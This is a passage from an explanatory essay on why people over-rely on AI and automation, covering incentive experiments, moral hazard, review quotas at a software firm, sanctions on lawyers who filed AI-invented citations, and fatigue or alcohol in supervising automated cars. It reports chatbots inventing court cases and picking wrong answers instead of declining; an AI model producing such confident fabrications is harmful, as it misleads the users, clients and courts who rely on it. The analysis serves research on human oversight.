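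In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. When the chatbot was wrong, they answered correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the others. But the incentives and feedback improved accuracy about as much when the chatbot was right, so the gap in accuracy between good and bad advice shrank only from 38 percentage points to 36.

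The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the money. People who follow the chatbot and are immediately told that its answer was wrong learn that the tool is unreliable, and might be more careful even without payment. Testing this would require two more groups, one with payment alone and one with feedback alone.

### When payment fails

Payment without feedback had a weaker effect in a study of a different kind of mistake, answering when it would be better to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash,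 nearly always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could ask the AI for advice declined only 6% of the time. The gap was larger when the experiment was repeated, at 44% and 3%. In three further experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is at least 50%.

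The clearest test reminded people of the payment rules before every question:

| Group | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate, perhaps because they asked for its advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, and were right less often. At these rates, a paid person with AI would lose about 6 cents per question and a paid person without it about half a cent, while someone who declined every question would lose nothing. The results were similar in the final experiment, where the AI's advice appeared automatically and payment raised the share of declined answers from 1% to 7%.

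The experiment that measured confidence suggests why payment did so little. Paid participants who had AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average but answered only 17% of the questions correctly. If their accuracy had matched their confidence, answering would have been the profitable choice. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, these people had the wrong value for P_AI. Raising the stakes makes effort more worthwhile, but it doesn't correct a user's belief about how accurate the tool is. A user who wrongly thinks the AI is more accurate than they are has no reason to reject its answer, however high the stakes.

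The questions were designed to mislead the AI, so the experiments do not show how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, though all failed on the hardest. Participants could reasonably have expected a chatbot to know about films, and nobody told them this one was nearly always wrong.

A bonus also failed to reduce overreliance in a more realistic task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Some saw the output of an AI fact-checker, including its evidence, reasoning and verdict. People in the bonus groups received an extra hour's pay if they judged at least 80% of their sentences correctly.

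The researchers focused on 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had the lowest confidence. Among people without AI help, the bonus made no significant difference to overall accuracy (67.3% without it, 68.9% with it). It did seem to help with the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). But the wrong verdicts still misled people who could earn a bonus. Their odds of judging those sentences correctly were about a third of the odds for people with the same bonus and no AI. Without a bonus, the ratio was a little under a half, so there is no sign that the bonus reduced overreliance. The comparison is imperfect because the groups with both AI and a bonus did the task a week later than the others.

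The bonus may have motivated raters less because it depended on reaching 80% accuracy. A rater who is right 70% of the time and judges 36 sentences has about a one in nine chance of reaching that target. Raters who think they are far below the target, or safely above it, gain little from checking another sentence. Paying for each right answer would give every rater a reason to keep checking.

### What might reconcile the results

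Jain and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions from an AI when they were paid more for correct answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) asked 114 people to solve difficult mazes with an AI's suggestions. Each person earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the study and $0.50 in the other.

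The experiments differ in what people had to do to earn the money and in whether more effort was likely to reveal an error:

| Experiment | What earned money | How effort could reveal an error | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | Solving an image alone and getting it right | Looking at the image | Much lower, but accuracy hardly changed |
| Vasconcelos et al. | Each correct maze | Tracing the path | Lower |
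| Shaw and Nave | Each right answer, with feedback | Working through the puzzle | People rejected twice as much wrong advice |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Each right answer, with a penalty for errors | Remembering the film or looking it up | Slightly lower |
| Jain and colleagues | Reaching 80% accuracy | Searching for evidence | No reduction found |

Payment seems to work best when the user already has everything needed to find the error. A person can solve a maze or a logic puzzle by concentrating harder, but concentration won't help them remember a film they never saw. Earlier research cited by Holstein and colleagues supports this explanation. It found that payment for performance improved the quality of paid online work only in tasks where more effort led to better work.

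Information about the tool may matter as much as payment. In the puzzle experiment, participants who got feedback could learn that the chatbot was unreliable, and participants in the image experiment could see how confident the tool was. Participants in the film experiment had neither kind of information. If so, payment would help least in cases like medical advice from a chatbot, where a patient already has a strong reason to get the right answer but may have no way to recognise a wrong one.

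This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the experiments also differed in their tools, payments and measures of reliance. The effect in the image experiment was large partly because participants earned money directly for rejecting the AI's answer. A better test would use the same tool and payment for two sets of questions, one that people could solve with more effort and one that they could not.

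### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear some of the harm. The term comes from insurance, where a driver whose insurer pays for every scratch has less reason to park carefully. Similarly, an AI user has less reason to check an answer when a client or patient would suffer from an error. Employers' output targets can make this worse by penalising slow work, while court sanctions can reduce it by penalising users for errors.

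Selection is the main difficulty with evidence for moral hazard. If insured drivers have more accidents, insurance may have made them careless, but people who expect accidents may also be more likely to buy insurance. Similarly, workers who make many errors with AI may have been careless before they started using it. Users also seldom escape the loss completely, so β is rarely zero. A doctor who harms a patient may lose their reputation, and most doctors care about their patients.

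Risk compensation means taking more risks in response to protection. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety features US law required in new cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers responded by driving more dangerously. He thought some of the danger had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians. Unlike moral hazard, which depends on who bears the losses from an accident, risk compensation can occur even when the driver bears all of them, because the protection has made an accident less likely or less severe.

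The quick check shows how the same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a tool has an error rate of 10% and the user gains or loses 1. The check is worth the effort, so the user makes it and catches errors in 6% of the tasks. The other 4% remain wrong, and the user fails to correct another 0.9%, so 4.9% of the final answers are wrong. If the developer then halves the tool's error rate to 5%, the check is no longer worth the effort, so the user stops checking and 5% of the final answers are wrong. The better tool saves the user some effort, but the answers are no more accurate.

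The main objection to Peltzman's argument is that people usually compensate for only part of the protection. Later studies generally found that seat-belt laws reduced deaths, even if some drivers became less careful. Similarly, in the earlier example of 500 tasks, a large enough improvement in the tool reduced missed errors even when the user stopped checking.

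## Quotas, deadlines and penalties at work

An employer can tell staff to check an AI tool's work carefully and still reward them only for speed. Suppose an insurance company expects each claims handler to send 40 letters in an eight-hour day, and its written policy requires them to check every letter that AI drafts. If producing a draft takes 4 minutes and checking it properly takes 12, a handler who follows the policy will send only 30. The manager sees the shortfall the same day, but an error in an unchecked letter may go unnoticed for months or indefinitely.

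The customer usually bears the loss first. A policyholder whose claim is wrongly refused loses the money unless they notice the mistake and appeal, and compensation can't undo a patient's permanent injury. The employer may pay later and the handler may lose their job, but only if someone discovers the error and traces it to them.

### A company that doubled its output

Pressure to work faster does not always lower quality by the usual measures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within 12 months. The company measured output as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into its code per engineer. It paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, including the agent Claude Code.

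The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

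This is evidence that pressure doesn't always lower quality, but the pressure may have mattered less than the tools. Output rose only slightly when the company announced the goal. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. An employer who doubled a quota without providing a faster tool might get a very different result.

Reverts are also a limited measure of quality. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is better than repairing it. They may leave in place code that works but is hard to maintain, or that contains a security flaw nobody has found. Growth in the number of merges also lowers the revert rate, because developers revert changes some time after merging them. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in a month and revert 20 of them six months later, when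 they are merging 1,800 a month. Those reverts equal 1.1% of the later month's merges, but 2% of the original changes.

The company's review process changed much more than its revert rate:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

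The number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. An approval without comment can mean the reviewer read the code closely and found nothing wrong, or barely looked at it. The target also gave developers little reason to review carefully, because an hour spent on a colleague's code added nothing to their own count.

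If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, reverts should have increased as they reviewed less. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught those faults instead, or human review had never caught many of them, or the faults had not yet caused trouble. He and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations were correct, and they warn that their measures miss defects and outages. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers carefully check a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed.

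### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers face penalties for unchecked errors, and courts publish many of these decisions. An early case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two lawyers represented a man suing an airline over an injury. According to Charlotin's public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, they used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

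The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them both for the original mistake and for misleading the court after the problem came up.

The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it had 2,203 by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In the United States, about 60% of the cases involve people representing themselves without a lawyer, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

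Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US cases involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. The database includes warnings as well as punishments. Only 158 of the 587 entries for US lawyers recorded a payment, and the median was $3,000.

The largest US payment was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery in which the lawyers' briefs cited 15 cases that did not exist. The judge called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Some news reports described the whole amount as a fine, but Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* breaks it down into a $15,500 fine and $94,704 for the other side's legal fees. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs. Law Times's *Lawyer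 who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) cites an expert who said this was the most any Canadian court or tribunal had ordered in such a case.

Some penalties threaten a lawyer's career more than their finances. In June 2026 a US appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The court said the penalty might have been lighter if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing.

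### Who pays for the error

The judge in the Oregon case permanently dismissed the clients' claims. One of the clients may have helped to produce the false citations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), but clients can lose out even when they had no part in the mistake. In *Mata*, the passenger sued after a two-year deadline had passed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, notes that the appeals court for that region had not settled whether a bankruptcy could pause the deadline. The passenger's lawyers could have made a real argument on that question, but they relied on invented cases, and he lost the chance to have it heard.

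*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains that a client can sue for malpractice but must show that the lawyer fell below the expected standard and that this caused a loss. A client like the passenger in *Mata* would find it hard to prove that the lawyer caused the loss, because most courts apply the two-year deadline strictly and he might have lost even with careful lawyers.

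Opponents also pay for the time spent searching for cases that do not exist. Rodriguez reports that in one set of four related cases, a judge ordered a lawyer to repay $85,568 that the other side had spent on responding. Federal Rule 11, which requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing a document, expressly allows a court to award these expenses only when the opponent asks for sanctions and wins. The opponent must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the document. A lawyer whose filing made an opponent spend thousands of dollars on checking can therefore avoid the bill by withdrawing it.

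Courts have begun to expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. A Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not done so, according to an ABA Journal article, but it did not punish him.

### Whether sanctions deter

In May 2023, when the *Mata* case became news, the software developer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) called this assumption naive. Some judges have reached a similar conclusion. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge decided that fines and embarrassment could not be deterring lawyers when there were so many cases to cite. She removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the bar, which regulates the profession.

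But a rising number of cases does not prove that sanctions have no effect. It could rise because more lawyers use AI, because each uses it more often, or because courts have become better at spotting invented citations. Growth in the number of lawyers using AI is unlikely to explain all of the recent increase. In a survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms already used generative AI in early 2025, so their number could not have doubled since then, while US cases involving lawyers were on course to more than double between 2025 and 2026. Nobody knows how many more cases there would have been without sanctions, or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

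According to deterrence theory, as Rodriguez describes it, a punishment works best when it is certain, severe and swift. Suppose a lawyer saves $600 worth of time by not checking a brief, and one unchecked brief in 100 leads to the median payment of $3,000. The average penalty is $30 per unchecked brief. To match the saving, the court would have to punish one unchecked brief in five, or raise the penalty to $60,000. These figures are invented, apart from the median payment, and they leave out damage to the lawyer's reputation. The saving also depends on how the lawyer is paid, because a lawyer who bills by the hour may be able to charge for the checking, while one on a fixed fee cannot.

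Some sanctions may affect what lawyers do after someone finds an error more than whether they check for errors beforehand. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases and found that serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the mistake. Lawyers who admit mistakes early may also have made smaller ones, so the admission may not explain the whole difference. Leniency gives lawyers a reason to correct the record, but it also slightly reduces the expected penalty for not checking.

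A better test of deterrence would be to check random samples of filings from courts with heavy penalties and courts with light ones. This would catch unreported errors and give an error rate instead of a count.

### Why trained lawyers fail to check

The lawyers in *Mata* did not realise that ChatGPT could invent cases. By 2025 that excuse was less convincing. The three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* worked for Butler Snow, a firm that had repeatedly warned its staff about AI and had policies on its use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). Lawyers' explanations in court may be self-serving, but they suggest several reasons why knowing the risk isn't enough.

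When several people work on a document, each can assume that another has checked it. One of the Butler Snow lawyers did not require his team to verify legal research and said they often reused material from similar cases, according to Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track*. Deadlines make this worse. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a local lawyer in a Delaware case said he had received a brief from his colleagues at the last minute. He accepted responsibility and avoided a fine, while the other two had to pay $3,000 each. But an Oregon judge ordered a local lawyer to pay about $14,000 for failing to catch an out-of-state colleague's false citations, according to Keckley's *Out-Of-State Counsel's Fake Citations Cost Oregon Atty $14K* (2026).

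Lawyers may also trust a tool because a legal publisher sells it. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers for 17% to 33% of queries, though companies had marketed some of them as free of such errors. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) describes a lawyer who admitted she had not independently checked the citations from her AI programs, and whose "blind trust" in them the court called unfounded. Her corrected filing still contained some of the false citations her opponents had pointed out.

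Invented cases can be hard to recognise from their text alone. UNC Law Library recounts that after the judge in *Mata* attached one to his decision as a warning, both of the main US legal databases briefly published the invented case in full, with working links. Another judge admitted that false authorities in a brief had persuaded him, or at least interested him, until he looked them up.

AI models can also supply an answer when an ordinary search would return nothing. Demir gave six models 1,670 passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (legal conclusions) the court had cited. None of the holdings was correct, and the models could choose "none", but they chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of cases. A lawyer who badly needs a supporting case may be especially reluctant to question one that appears to fit.

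A lawyer can check in a minute that a cited case exists, but may need an hour to read the decision and check that it supports the argument. Demir reports that in 933 of the cases in Charlotin's database, someone cited a real authority for something it did not support. Lawyers may also check citations too early. One told a court that he had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and had not checked the citations after the program changed them.

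### Accountability for accuracy

Psychologists have used simulated flights to test whether people check automation more carefully when they expect to answer for their work. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a similar simulation in which 80 students kept an aircraft on target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

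The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these 6, while students working without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave 6 wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (89 out of 100, compared with 84), because the aid was usually right.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested different kinds of accountability and found that two reduced automation bias: accountability for overall performance and accountability for the accuracy of decisions. A quota instead makes people accountable for how much they produce. In the insurance example, the manager could pick two letters a day and ask the handler to show how they had checked them. The manager would also have to lower the target to give the handler time for the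 checks.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance in simulated flights. The instruction may have added little because pilots already feel accountable in their normal work. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to compare the automation with other instruments, and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back at the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

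The same could be true of lawyers, who are already responsible for every document they sign. But a lawyer can file many unchecked briefs before anyone asks about one, whereas people in an experiment can expect questions soon. Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that there is little research on accountability when people work with automation, so it is uncertain whether frequent questions would work better than occasional fines.

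### AI-written safety documents

An error in a workplace safety document can injure someone who had no part in writing or checking it, such as a repair worker who relies on its steps for cutting off a machine's power. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) describes an October survey of safety professionals and frontline workers by Tradesafe, a company that sells safety equipment. Of the frontline workers, 20% said they had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI-written safety document, and 36% said they had come across such documents with outdated requirements, vague instructions, wrong information or missing steps.

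Only 23% of the safety professionals said that AI-written documents got an independent review before use, and only 18% of workers said their employer had a formal policy on who was accountable for errors. The article presents the remaining 77% and 82% as signs of missing reviews and policies, but some of these respondents may not have known the answer, since a frontline worker might easily be unaware of a policy.

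The 20% figure is the share of people surveyed who said they had witnessed an adverse outcome, not an accident rate. If ten people at a site with 50 workers saw the same incident, that single incident would produce a figure of 20%. An "adverse outcome" could range from a delay to a serious injury, and a witness may not know whether the document caused it or whether AI wrote the faulty part. How far the results apply to other workplaces depends on how many people Tradesafe surveyed and how it found them. Tradesafe may also benefit from concern about workplace safety.

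The survey also does not compare AI-written documents with human-written ones, which can be vague or out of date too. Inspectors could make that comparison by checking a random sample of each against the machines they describe, without knowing which documents were AI-written.

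## Tired or intoxicated people supervising automation

A worker can have the knowledge, time and incentive to check an AI tool's output but be too impaired to do so. Someone affected by sleep loss, intoxication or acute mental illness may miss a problem, misjudge it, or respond too slowly or clumsily. They may also not realize they are impaired, and so see no reason to slow down, ask for help or stop.

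How much a user's impairment matters depends on what the user still has to do. A drunk passenger in a self-driving taxi only has to choose the right destination and get out safely. An equally drunk driver supervising a car that steers and brakes by itself may have only a few seconds to notice that it is heading for a stopped lorry, decide what to do and take over, all of which alcohol can make harder.

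SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades cars from Level 0 to Level 5 by how they divide this job. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2502* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes its definitions. In plain words, they are:

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helps in emergencies at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving |
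| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing while it is on |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise, while robotaxis are Level 4 and don't need supervision from an occupant. Alcohol should therefore stop mattering at Level 4, but only while the system is on. If a car can drive itself only on motorways, its owner still has to be sober to drive the rest of the trip.

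Level 3 is the hardest case, because the driver may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to act at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a sober driver fails at 1% of the takeovers a car needs, and a drunk driver fails at 10%. Over 20,000 trips, a car that needs a takeover on one trip in 20 will need 1,000 of them, and drunk drivers will fail at 100 instead of 10. A car that needs a takeover on one trip in 2,000 will need only 10, and drunk drivers will fail at one. Better automation therefore makes a given drunk trip safer. But it could also do harm if the car's reputation persuades people to drive home drunk when they would otherwise have taken a taxi, because each of those trips adds a new risk.

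The danger of impairment depends on how urgently a person must act, as well as how often. A driver cannot postpone taking over from an automated car, but a programmer who has been drinking can usually wait until morning to review a coding agent's work. The programmer is much more dangerous if the agent is working on a live database and needs approval at midnight to delete part of it.

### A night without sleep

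In an experiment published in 2011, three psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology found that tired people checked the machine more and trusted it less. The opposite might be expected, since checking takes effort.

Thirty-two engineering students ran a simulated life-support system that kept the air in a cabin safe to breathe. When something broke, such as a valve, an alarm came on. The student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. The students' two smaller jobs were to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and to click on an icon whenever it appeared.

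Each student did a daytime session and, a week before or after it, a session from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students worked alone in the first and last blocks, and in the middle three a decision aid named the cause of each fault. For half of the students, the aid also carried out all the steps of the repair once the student confirmed. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stayed visible for 10 seconds.

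The researchers warned the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, 7 followed it, compared with only 1 of the 16 who received it while staying up all night.

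| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Share of the necessary readings that students checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Self-rated sleepiness (1 to 7) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Reaction time in a simple test | 293 milliseconds | 309 milliseconds |

The extra three seconds may only mean that tired people are slower, but slowness doesn't explain why they looked at more of the readings. Checking also seems to have determined who caught the error. Among the students who encountered the failure during the day, the 9 who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to test it, while the 7 who followed it had opened 62% of those readings on average.

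The students' extra care at night left them slower to click on the icon, and they got slower as the session went on, though they recorded the carbon dioxide level about as reliably as in the daytime. The more automated aid let its users repair faults as quickly at night as during the day. But when the researchers took it away for the last block, those students had much more trouble working by hand at night than in the daytime, while students with the simpler aid did not. This pattern was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05) and needs to be replicated, but it is worrying for anyone who gives a tired person a highly automated tool that may stop working.

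The researchers think this happened because people under strain protect the task they consider most important by trying harder and letting smaller tasks slip. The students did rate the night session as taking more effort. They may have been making up for a risk they knew about, or using the checks to stay awake. The result still surprised the researchers, because in earlier experiments with similar simulations, people who had lost a night's sleep gathered less information while monitoring the system.

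The main finding is fragile because each group had only 16 people. An exact test gives p = 0.04 for 7 errors against 1. If one more tired student had followed the wrong diagnosis, p would have been 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Each student also encountered only one failure, so the experiment cannot show whether tired students would have stayed careful through a second or third.

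The setting favoured careful behaviour in several ways. The students were 19 to 32 years old, had trained for four hours and had passed a test. They had recently been warned that the aid could be wrong. Their workload was fairly low, and the researchers thought the extra checking might occur only under such conditions. The impairment was also mild by one measure, with reaction times only about 5% longer. A nurse on a fourth night shift with a full ward may be far more tired and unable to make the extra effort.

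### Tired sonar operators

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that tested a different kind of aid on people trained for the work. The analysis covered 36 military personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images of the sea floor for objects that resembled real underwater threats. The aid circled possible targets, but it missed some and circled some harmless objects. The operators accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence in every object they reported.

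Everyone did four sessions, one of them without the aid while they were still alert. The results with the aid were:

| Measure | Alert (morning or evening) | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong circles accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct circles rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| How well confidence matched accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

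The tired operators did not accept more of the aid's mistakes, which fits the Berlin result. But this evidence was inconclusive, because the data were about equally likely whether or not fatigue had an effect. Fatigue most clearly impaired the operators' ability to judge their own accuracy. The score in the last row is roughly the chance that an operator felt surer about a randomly chosen correct detection than about a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not distinguish between them. The score fell because the operators' confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same.

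This could matter a great deal in practice, since the navy uses such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or remove a threat. The operators knew they were tired, rating their sleepiness at about 8 out of 9 by the end, but this did not help them tell which of their decisions were wrong.

The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from fatigue and could also explain why the operators finished sooner. They trusted the aid less as the night went on, but by then they had also seen more of its mistakes. Smith and colleagues suggest that the aid helped keep performance steady, but the experiment cannot show this because nobody worked without the aid while tired. When the operators were alert, the aid barely changed how many targets they found.

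Some researchers still assume that tired people rely on automation too much. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, a 2023 review, lists fatigue among the conditions that make complacency worse, along with complex work and having too many tasks at once, but it presents this as a general statement, not an experimental result. It may still be right about hospitals, where these conditions often occur together. The sonar operators were tired but not rushed, because they had up to three hours for a task that took them less than two. A radiologist near the end of a long shift may be tired and rushed.

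### Alcohol and takeovers

Alcohol impairs driving at every stage from seeing a hazard to braking for it, but researchers have rarely studied its effects in automated cars. *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* (Dong, Cha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 experiments, only two of which involved automation. One measured how well people kept their lane and speed. The car drifted more when the driver had drunk more, so the driver was presumably still steering. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how alcohol affects people supervising automation.

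The other experiment did test takeovers, using a simulated Level 3 car and drivers with blood alcohol levels of 0%, 0.05% or 0.08% (the legal limit in most of the United States). In seven situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, spoken and visual alerts prompted the driver to take over. Drivers with more alcohol in their blood took longer to do so.

Experiments on ordinary driving would predict this result. Dong and colleagues describe slower reactions to signs, hazards and pedestrians, and more steering errors at blood alcohol levels as low as 0.02%. But a single takeover experiment is weak evidence for a danger that lawmakers and carmakers have to judge precisely, and it tested levels only up to 0.08%. Drivers whom police find asleep at the wheel have often drunk much more. Nearly all of the 53 experiments also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

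The Berlin students made up for their tiredness by checking more. Drinkers may be less likely to do this, partly because they misjudge their own state. In one experiment in the review, people underestimated their blood alcohol. In others, binge drinkers felt less sedated and more confident about driving than other people did after the same dose. People still generally rated their driving as worse the more they had drunk, so they seem to know that alcohol impairs them but underestimate how much.

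Some driving results are similar. In one experiment, sober drivers slowed down when they had a second task, but drunk drivers didn't. Several other experiments found that drinkers broke the speed limit more often. This is the opposite of protecting the main task. But in another experiment, drivers who had drunk a moderate amount slowed down more often than sober drivers to avoid collisions, which looks like an attempt to compensate.

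To settle whether alcohol and sleep loss differ in this way, researchers would need to compare them directly. For example, they could repeat the Berlin experiment with a third group who had been drinking, and record how many readings each group checked before the aid failed. The result would also be more useful for other AI tools than takeover times are. Someone approving a coding agent's commands after four drinks seldom needs fast reactions, but does need to suspect that a command might be wrong and want to check. The driving experiments measure neither, so any estimate of how alcohol affects the use of coding agents or chatbots is an extrapolation.

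### When a drunk person is driving

Early on 24 April 2026, police in Florida found a woman unresponsive behind the wheel of a Tesla that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. According to IBTimes UK's *Drunk Woman Driving Home Via Tesla Autopilot Apprehended, Charged With DUI* (2026), investigators said that Autopilot had issued repeated warnings, got no response, and slowed the car to a halt. Police said she was more than twice over the legal alcohol limit and charged her with driving under the influence. The article does not include the outcome of the case.

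If the account is accurate, the car did what its makers intended and still stopped in the path of other traffic. Its warnings could help only a driver who was able to respond, and its last resort was to stop where it was. An unconscious driver in an ordinary car would very probably have crashed, so the automation may have saved her life. But it made the roads safer that night only if she would have driven anyway. If she would have called a taxi without it, it put other people at risk.

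California tried in 2026 to spell out that people in this position are driving. State law forbids anyone with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more to "drive a vehicle", but the statutes do not define "drive". Courts require evidence that the person intentionally made the vehicle move, even slightly. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel can count as driving. The Senate Committee on Public Safety thought that someone who sits in the driver's seat of a partly automated car and deliberately sets it moving probably does as well. It would be much harder to prove that a person in the back of a fully autonomous car had driven it.

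The bill AB 2502 originally would have defined "drive", for drink-driving offences, to include moving a car at SAE automation Levels 0 to 3. Two motoring clubs argued for including Level 3 because these cars can require the driver to take over, often within seconds, and a drunk driver cannot do so safely.

The state Senate then removed the levels. According to CalMatters' *AB 2502* (2026), the final text covered "driver support features" that require a person to supervise the car, including those that ask the person to take control. It excluded systems that need no supervision and never ask a person to take control. This is close to the principle that impairment matters in proportion to how much the tool still requires of its user. Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against it.

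The governor vetoed the bill on 27 September 2026. He agreed with its aim but objected that it left terms such as "driver support features" undefined. Police and courts might have had to work out what a car's software could do before deciding whether a drunk person had been driving. He also noted that existing law had worked in the case that inspired the bill. In that case, a Tesla driver passed out on a bridge in San Francisco in 2018 and, when he woke, told an officer that the car was "on autopilot", but a court still convicted him.

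The veto suggests that the principle is hard to turn into a rule. An engineer can say exactly what a system requires of its user, but a roadside officer may not know which system was on, and the same car may need supervision on some roads but not others. The original wording had the advantage of a published definition for each level, but an officer would still have had to find out which level was in use. The governor asked the legislature to try again in 2027 with rules that also cover other traffic offences.

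### Fatigue from supervising AI

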